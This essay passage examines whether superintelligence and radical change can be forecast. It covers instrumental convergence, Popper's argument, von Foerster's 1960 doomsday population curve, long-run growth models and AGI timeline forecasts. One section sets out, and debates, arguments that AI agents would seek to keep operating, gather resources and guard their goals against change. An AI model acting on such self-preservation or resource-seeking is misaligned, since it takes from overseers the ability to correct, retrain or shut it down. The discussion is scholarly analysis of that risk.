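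Chaos limits a superintelligence's long-range plans more than its ability to get what it wants. It could act often and adjust to what happened, or change its surroundings to make them more predictable. Similarly, a good pinball player doesn't need to predict 12 bounces, because she can watch the ball and correct its course with the flippers. This is a reason to doubt the sceptics described in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, who argue that a complex environment limits intelligence because it limits prediction.

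### Knowing its aims

A chess player knows what the opponent is trying to do, but people might not know this about a superintelligence. In 1998 Bostrom thought they would probably have a good idea of its goals. People would build the superintelligence or become it, so they could influence its values, and its technology would let it arrange the world to suit those values. One could then forecast the long-term future by listing the values that its most influential creators might hold and working out which world would best satisfy each. He called this the track hypothesis because events, once on a track towards one of these worlds, would keep moving towards it.

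Bostrom recognised two gaps in predicting a superintelligence's behaviour from its creators' values. Working out which arrangement of matter would produce the most pleasure, for example, might be very hard, and even someone who knew the answer could not imagine how such pleasure would feel. Designers might also make a serious mistake and give the superintelligence values they hadn't intended. Bostrom treated such a mistake as an exception, while Yudkowsky and Soares now expect unintended values by default. If they are right, the values that determine what a superintelligence does might not be among its creators' own.

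Two later papers offered a way to predict an agent's behaviour without knowing its aims. Stephen Omohundro, in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and Bostrom, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), argued that agents with very different goals would find many of the same means useful, an idea called instrumental convergence. An AI whose goal is to prove theorems and one whose goal is to protect a forest can both do more if they stay in operation, control more resources and become more intelligent. *Vingean uncertainty* gives the example of explorers who find a huge alien machine with metal pipes and superconducting cables. They could tell that it moved energy efficiently and that something intelligent had designed it, without knowing what the energy was for.

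One of Bostrom's 1998 predictions fits this pattern. He expected a superintelligence to spread through space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. This is reasonable for an agent that wants as much as possible of anything made from matter and energy, but less convincing for an agent with a goal it can achieve on one planet, unless that agent also wants protection from distant rivals.

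Omohundro and Bostrom also expected agents to protect their goals from change. Suppose an AI's goal is to prove theorems, but it could rewrite itself to collect stamps instead. It would prove 1,000 theorems if it kept its goal, or prove 10 and collect 5,000 stamps if it switched. It decides before the change, while it still cares only about theorems, so it keeps its goal. In a common illustration, Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he does not now want anyone to die. If the argument is right, an agent's aims will stay the same as it becomes more intelligent, and anyone who learns them early will still know them later.

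Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that rationality does not require agents to preserve their goals. Being rational about means requires taking suitable steps towards whatever goals one has, while being rational about ends requires good reasons for having those goals. Instrumental convergence is supposed to depend only on rationality about means. Someone who intends to run a marathon but never trains is irrational in this sense, but someone who gives up the idea of running is not, because she never has the goal while failing to take the steps it requires. The same is true of an AI that abandons its goal.

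This seems right about goals that lapse, but less convincing about goals that an agent deliberately changes. Taking Gandhi's pill is an action, and he still wants to prevent deaths when he decides whether to swallow it. If he can foresee that it will lead him to kill, taking it is a bad means to an end he has at that moment. One reader of an online post about the paper made the related complaint that the dispute is mostly about the word "goal". This reader fears agents that care about something the way Gandhi cares about avoiding murder, whatever philosophers call it.

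Another objection to the paper depends on whether an agent judges each future situation by the values it has now or by the values it will have at the time. If the theorem-proving AI uses its present values, it compares 1,000 theorems with 10 and keeps its goal. If it uses its future values, it compares 1,000 theorems with 5,000 stamps and switches goals. Neither method involves a mistake about means. The objector thinks people will probably build AI that uses its present values, because humans roughly do the same and nobody has a good plan for making very useful AI that works differently. So goal preservation is a plausible forecast for agents that use their present values, but Southan, Ward and Semler are right that intelligence alone doesn't guarantee it.

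Other philosophers have questioned whether different goals call for the same means. Gallow's *Instrumental Convergence?* uses decision theory to examine what an agent would do if its basic desires were chosen at random. He finds some tendency for it to preserve its desires and keep its options open, but considers this only weak support for the fear that superintelligence will be catastrophic. Sharadin (2024) argues that the case for convergence needs an account of what it means for an action to "promote" a goal, and that neither of the two accounts he considers supports the frightening conclusions. These criticisms weaken convergence as a prediction about every possible superintelligence, but they matter less for an AI whose goals would obviously benefit from more computers and money, as many commercial goals would.

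### People who change what they want

The idea that agents try to preserve their goals describes people poorly. A smoker may take medicine to get rid of a craving, and a student may choose a university partly in the hope that it will change what she cares about. Bostrom allowed for this in 2012, because an agent may have goals about which goals to have. Such people want to change what they want, so an observer who knows only their present desires will make poor long-term forecasts.

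Inheritance is a better guide to the first enhanced people, because they would start with ordinary human motives, as would an accurate brain emulation. But if they could edit their own motives, this guide would become less reliable with each change. If every revision left 95% of a person's aims as they were, only about 8% of the original aims would remain after 50 revisions, even though each change looked small to the person who made it.

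Vinge raised a similar problem about immortality. A mind that never grew would resemble "a repeating tape loop" after a few thousand years, so anyone who wanted to live indefinitely would have to become much greater. He wondered what fellow-feeling this later being could have with the person it used to be. The question also has practical importance for anyone deciding whether to begin such a change.

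In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul considers an offer to become a vampire. No human can know what being a vampire is like without becoming one, and the change would also alter what the person values. The usual way to make a decision is to estimate how good and how likely each outcome is. Here the person can't estimate how good life as a vampire would be, and it is unclear whether she should judge it by her present values or a vampire's. Paul thinks that having a first child is a real decision of the same kind. She suggests that people can still choose rationally by asking whether they want to discover what the new life is like, instead of whether they will enjoy it.

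A modest enhancement does not fit Paul's description. Someone who takes a drug that slightly improves her memory has a good idea of what to expect. A change that altered her motives, or let her grasp subjects no human had ever understood, would fit much better.

She could ask people who had already had the treatment, and their answers would be useful evidence about side effects. But the first person to try it would have nobody to ask. Just as every vampire might recommend becoming a vampire, earlier patients might recommend the treatment because it had changed the standards by which they judged it, and later patients would have to keep that in mind.

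Paul's argument is about what a person can know of her own future experience, so it gives little support to step 6. Doctors can predict fairly well that a new parent will sleep less and spend more on food, even if the parent has no idea how parenthood will feel. Observers might similarly predict that an enhanced mathematician would solve harder problems, though she could not judge beforehand whether she would be glad of the change. A temporary treatment would let her try the enhancement first, but once it wore off she might remember only that a proof had seemed obvious, and no longer see why.

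## Predicting the pace and dates of radical change

People who could not follow a superhuman mind's reasoning might still be able to estimate when such minds will appear, or how fast the world will change afterwards. If step 6 means that nobody can forecast anything about what follows, it rules out these estimates too. One philosophical argument that such forecasting is impossible doesn't depend on superhuman minds, and it can now be compared with a long record of extrapolated trends and predicted dates.

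### Popper's argument

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that nobody can predict the course of history. "Historicism" was his name for the belief, which he attributed to Marx among others, that history follows laws from which people can foretell it. The core of his argument is short:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
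2. Nobody can predict, by scientific methods, how knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.

The first premise is hard to dispute. A forecaster in 1900 who did not foresee nuclear weapons or the contraceptive pill could not have foreseen the Cold War or the size of modern families.

The argument depends mostly on its second premise, which Deutsch also defends. Popper claimed to have proved it logically. He imagined a predictor, human or machine, trying to work out its own future results, and argued that it could never finish before those results arrived. He extended the argument to whole societies by treating them as groups of predictors that affect one another. The proof does not rule out prediction by an outsider. A superhuman mind might foresee what human scientists would discover over the next century, but by the same reasoning it could not foresee its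 own discoveries.

The premise is convincing about what people will discover, but much less convincing about how fast they will discover it. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year for ten years. He was roughly right, although he could not have described most of the inventions that made the doubling possible.

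Popper said that his argument rules out social prediction only to the extent that events depend on new knowledge, and that economists, for instance, can still test theories by predicting what will happen under stated conditions. Some facts about the future hardly depend on new knowledge. For example, a child born in 2026 after embryo selection cannot be a 28-year-old geneticist before 2054.

Popper also warned against treating trends as laws. A law holds whenever its conditions are met, while a trend is only a fact about a particular period and can end when circumstances change. He gave the example of population growth and wrote that a trend lasting thousands of years might change within a decade.

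### A population forecast for November 2026

Three years later, a group at the University of Illinois published a forecast of the kind Popper had warned about. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and fitted a curve to them:

N = 179 billion ÷ T^0.99

where *N* is the number of people and *T* is the number of years left until late 2026. As *T* approaches zero, *N* goes to infinity. The best-fitting date was 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years, and the paper's title made it Friday, 13 November 2026, which was also von Foerster's birthday.

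Von Foerster and his colleagues based the curve on the assumption that a larger population would be better at overcoming natural limits, because people can communicate and work together. Fruit flies in a bottle, by contrast, compete for food, so their numbers grow more slowly as the bottle fills. In the researchers' equation, the percentage growth rate roughly doubles whenever the population doubles. This is hyperbolic growth, the same pattern as in Bostrom's model of machine intelligence. Each doubling takes about half of the time left before the curve reaches infinity.

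The curve fitted the 24 estimates well, with a typical error of about 7%. According to the paper, Charlemagne could have used it to predict doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. The curve did worse outside the period studied. Extended backwards, it puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. The paper accepted this as a sign that the assumption about communication does not apply so far back.

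| Year | Population on the curve (billions) | UN estimate (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |

For more than thirty years the world had more people than the curve predicted. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that this was still true in 1994, halfway to doomsday. The demographers who attacked the paper had often made worse predictions. Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth’s Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) describes a retrospective essay in *Science* by the economist Javier Birchenall, who found that the curve consistently beat conventional projections in the 1960s and 1970s. One of the critics, Harold Dorn, wrote in 1962 that the forecast would set a record for "the short length of time required to demonstrate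 its unreliability", according to The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026).

The critics were right about the end of the curve, however. The Week reports their objection that a population cannot double in less than the nine months of a pregnancy. On the curve, the doubling time falls to nine months about a year and a half before doomsday, when the population would already be about 120 billion. So the forecast was certain to fail by 2025, but this objection couldn't show that it would fail as early as the 1990s.

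Von Foerster's forecast failed because people began to have fewer children. Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026) quotes the demographer Dean Spears, who says that population had grown mainly because more children survived, not because families had more of them. Death rates can only fall so far, and once most children survive, parents tend to have fewer. Education and paid work for women, contraception and the move to cities also lowered birth rates. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told the magazine that von Foerster had described the pattern of population growth correctly just as it stopped holding.

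The population growth rate peaked at about 2.3% a year in 1963, according to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction*, three decades before the total fell behind the curve. By 1993 the curve required growth of 2.9% a year, but the actual rate was about 1.5%. Someone watching birth rates could have seen the feedback weakening while the total still made the forecast look accurate.

Popular Science puts the current world population at about 8.3 billion. The Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) projected 8.2 billion for July 2026, so even the present number is uncertain by about 100 million. *Growing or shrinking?* (Foxen, 2024) reports that the UN expects a peak of around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

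Von Foerster and his colleagues' forecast of doomsday was conditional. The line under their title says that population will approach infinity "if it grows as it has grown", and they proposed avoiding this by halving the birth rate. According to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), the birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960, although no worldwide programme brought this about. Growth did not continue as before, so the forecast was never refuted. Its margin of 5.5 years measured only how well the dates fitted the curve, not how likely the curve was to stop applying.

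A different starting point would also have changed the forecast. Birchenall calculates that someone in 200 BCE who extended the trend since the start of farming would have expected today's population by the year 1000. He recommends the same caution about AI, according to Alto Adige's *Un flop la stima del 1960 sulla crescita record della popolazione*. Rapid progress can be real and important, but it won't necessarily accelerate forever.

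### Longer records of growth

The failed forecast can also support the opposite view of AI. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, argues that the loop in von Foerster's model was real and that falling birth rates broke it. More people had produced more ideas, which made it possible to feed more people. Once richer societies stopped having more children, wealth no longer produced more inventors. AI might restore the loop, because a company can spend its money on more computers and run more artificial researchers on them.

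Economists have looked for the same pattern in output instead of population. In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), Hanson fitted about two million years of estimated world production with three periods of steady growth: hunting, farming and industry. Production doubled roughly every 200,000 years in the hunting period and every 900 years in the farming period, and it now doubles about every 15 years. Hanson suggested that another period might begin within a century, and that production might then double in days or weeks. If growth in that period were a hundred times faster than it is now, production would double about every eight weeks.

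This forecast rests on two transitions, from hunting to farming and from farming to industry, and Hanson himself said that they only weakly suggest a third. The pattern also doesn't explain what would cause a third transition. Even the dates of past transitions depend on the method used. Naudé (2026), in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, puts the start of the Industrial Revolution at about 1700, but only by assuming that humanity first had to complete six unlikely steps. Naudé thinks the growth that followed marks a terminal phase of human existence, not a stage before something faster.

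In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman fitted a smooth accelerating curve with random shocks to estimates of world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. In the fitted model, output almost certainly goes to infinity, with a median date of 2047. Roodman took the infinity as a sign that the model leaves something out, such as natural resources, rather than as a literal forecast. He showed that when a model includes resources, output can collapse instead.

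The shocks were meant to represent the ordinary ups and downs of history, but growth was faster than the model predicted during the industrial revolution and slower in recent decades, so a single equation doesn't fit the whole period very well. Estimates of output before about 1800 are partly guesses, and for most of that time economists derive them largely from estimates of population. Roodman's curve is therefore much less independent of von Foerster's than it looks, and the slowdown since the 1960s affects both.

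In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the Nobel-winning economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of an approaching "singularity", meaning a sharp acceleration of economic growth caused by computing and AI. He reasoned that this would happen if information technology could easily replace other inputs. How easily inputs can replace each other also determines whether computing is a bottleneck in AI research. If a singularity were approaching, productivity growth should be rising, and owners of machines and software should be receiving a growing share of all income. Nordhaus found that productivity growth was not rising, and that capital's share of income was rising too slowly to bring about a singularity within the next few decades.

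Those tests use American data from before companies had widely adopted language models, so they can't settle what is happening now. They would be worth repeating every few years because they look for a change in the economy itself, not just in computers. Thorstad thinks it should be uncontroversial that machine intelligence will not explode, but treats economic claims of this kind as separate, weaker and worth serious consideration.

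### Predicted dates

Writers on the singularity have often been more specific than the economists. Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. In a 1996 essay that he later withdrew, Yudkowsky, then a teenager, predicted a singularity in 2021. Neither event happened by the predicted date.

Vinge's fellow science fiction writer Charles Platt had pointed out that for thirty years AI enthusiasts had been promising results within the next thirty. Vinge therefore gave both an earliest and a latest date, saying he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. It did not arrive before 2005, and whether it will arrive by 2030 is still unknown.

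Kurzweil's predictions also remain unresolved. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person through conversation. He dated the singularity to 2045, when he expects the machine intelligence created each year to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence was in 2005, but there is no agreed test for whether it has happened. He kept both dates in a 2024 sequel. Whether the Turing test has already been passed may depend on the rules. In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that judges in five-minute conversations picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, but a bet Kurzweil made in 2002 requires two-hour interviews.

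In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Yudkowsky's prediction of 25 years and Kurzweil's of 24 are typical. This range is suspiciously convenient because it is near enough to interest an audience but too far away for anyone to check soon. The pattern doesn't show that the latest predictions are wrong, though, since a forecast that people keep repeating can eventually be right.

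Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts. Katja Grace of AI Impacts later traced this result to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed, so the result is not evidence that expertise is useless. People who publish predicted dates are also an unusual group, because someone who expects nothing for 200 years has little reason to write about it.

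Predictions about enhancing people have also been too early. One example is the forecast in the 2016 blog post that accurate genetic prediction of intelligence would be possible within five to ten years. But there are far fewer such predictions, and nobody seems to have studied them systematically.

Forecasts have also put AI advances too late. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, experts gave AI an 8.6% chance of reaching gold-medal standard by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. Superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, gave it 2.3%. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached that standard in July 2025. The Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) says that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert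 is still substantially underestimating progress.

The early and late errors are compatible because the forecasts were about different things. Good, Yudkowsky and Vinge predicted a transformation of the world, while the tournament's forecasters predicted a score on a test. Someone could underestimate progress on every test and still expect the transformation much too soon.

### Current forecasts

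The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel again in April and May 2026 and published the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The median forecast was an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Metaculus, a website that combines volunteers' predictions, has two questions with different definitions. Its dates below are from July 2026.

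| Forecasters | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, about 1,800 people | One system passes a modest Turing test, a reasoning test and a school mathematics exam, and learns a difficult video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, about 1,900 people | One system passes a two-hour Turing test and hard tests of knowledge and programming, and can assemble a model car | October 2032 |
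| Institute's superforecasters | AI outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
| Institute's experts | The same | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

Much of the gap between 2028 and 2050 comes from the definitions. A system could meet the first Metaculus definition and still be worse at accountancy than an ordinary accountant. The Institute's dates also leave out the possibility that AGI doesn't arrive this century. Someone who held both of the experts' median views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 80% × 50%, or 40%.

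Survey forecasts can change with the wording of the question, even when two definitions seem almost the same. Grace and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), asked researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. For the full automation of every occupation, the date was 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The first date was also thirteen years earlier than in a similar survey a year before. It is therefore hard to treat an average of such answers as a measurement of when AI will arrive.

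The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, relies more on explicit models. In its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, an AI company builds a superhuman programmer in March 2027. By the end of 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, had moved his median estimate for AGI to around 2030. One of the main inputs to the group's models is METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimated that this horizon doubles every 4 to 4.5 months.

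In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more, and warned that it cannot reliably measure longer horizons with its current tasks. Getting from 16 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours requires about seven doublings. That would take around two and a half years at the AI Futures Project's rate, but four years at METR's 2019 to 2025 rate of one doubling every seven months. Both calculations assume the trend continues well beyond the range METR can measure.

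### From test scores to social change

Even with a correct forecast of the time horizon, we could predict little about jobs or the economy. An AI with a horizon of one working year would fail half of all tasks of that length. If a project needed five such tasks to succeed, each with an even chance, it would succeed about 3% of the time. Checking and repeating the work could improve the odds, but only if somebody could tell good work from bad. METR's tasks are also mostly about software and have clear goals, whereas a manager's work may be largely deciding what the goal should be.

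Institutions add delays that tests of AI don't measure. In 2016 Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because within five or perhaps ten years AI would read scans better than they did. AI did become very good at reading many kinds of scan, but American training programmes still offered a record number of places for radiologists in 2025, as Deena Mousa describes in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025). Radiologists do much besides reading scans, regulators and insurers still want a doctor to be responsible, and hospitals order more scans when each one takes less time.

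Electric power was similarly slow to change factories. The economic historian Paul David found that American factories got little extra productivity from electric motors until the 1920s, about forty years after the first power stations opened. Owners first replaced the steam engine with one large motor, and gained much more once they had rebuilt their factories around many small ones. AI might spread faster, since companies can install software without replacing a building. But even with a perfect forecast of electric motors, an engineer in 1890 could not have predicted when productivity would rise without also knowing when owners would rebuild their factories.

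Predicting better embryo selection is likewise different from predicting its effects. Suppose embryo selection could reliably add 5 IQ points and 1% of parents used it. The average IQ of that generation would rise by 0.05 points. The number of people above 145 would rise by about 2%, because their share would nearly triple among the children of that 1%. If half of all parents used it, the number above 145 would almost double. How many parents will use it can't be predicted from genetics, because that depends on prices, laws and how many people are willing to go through IVF.
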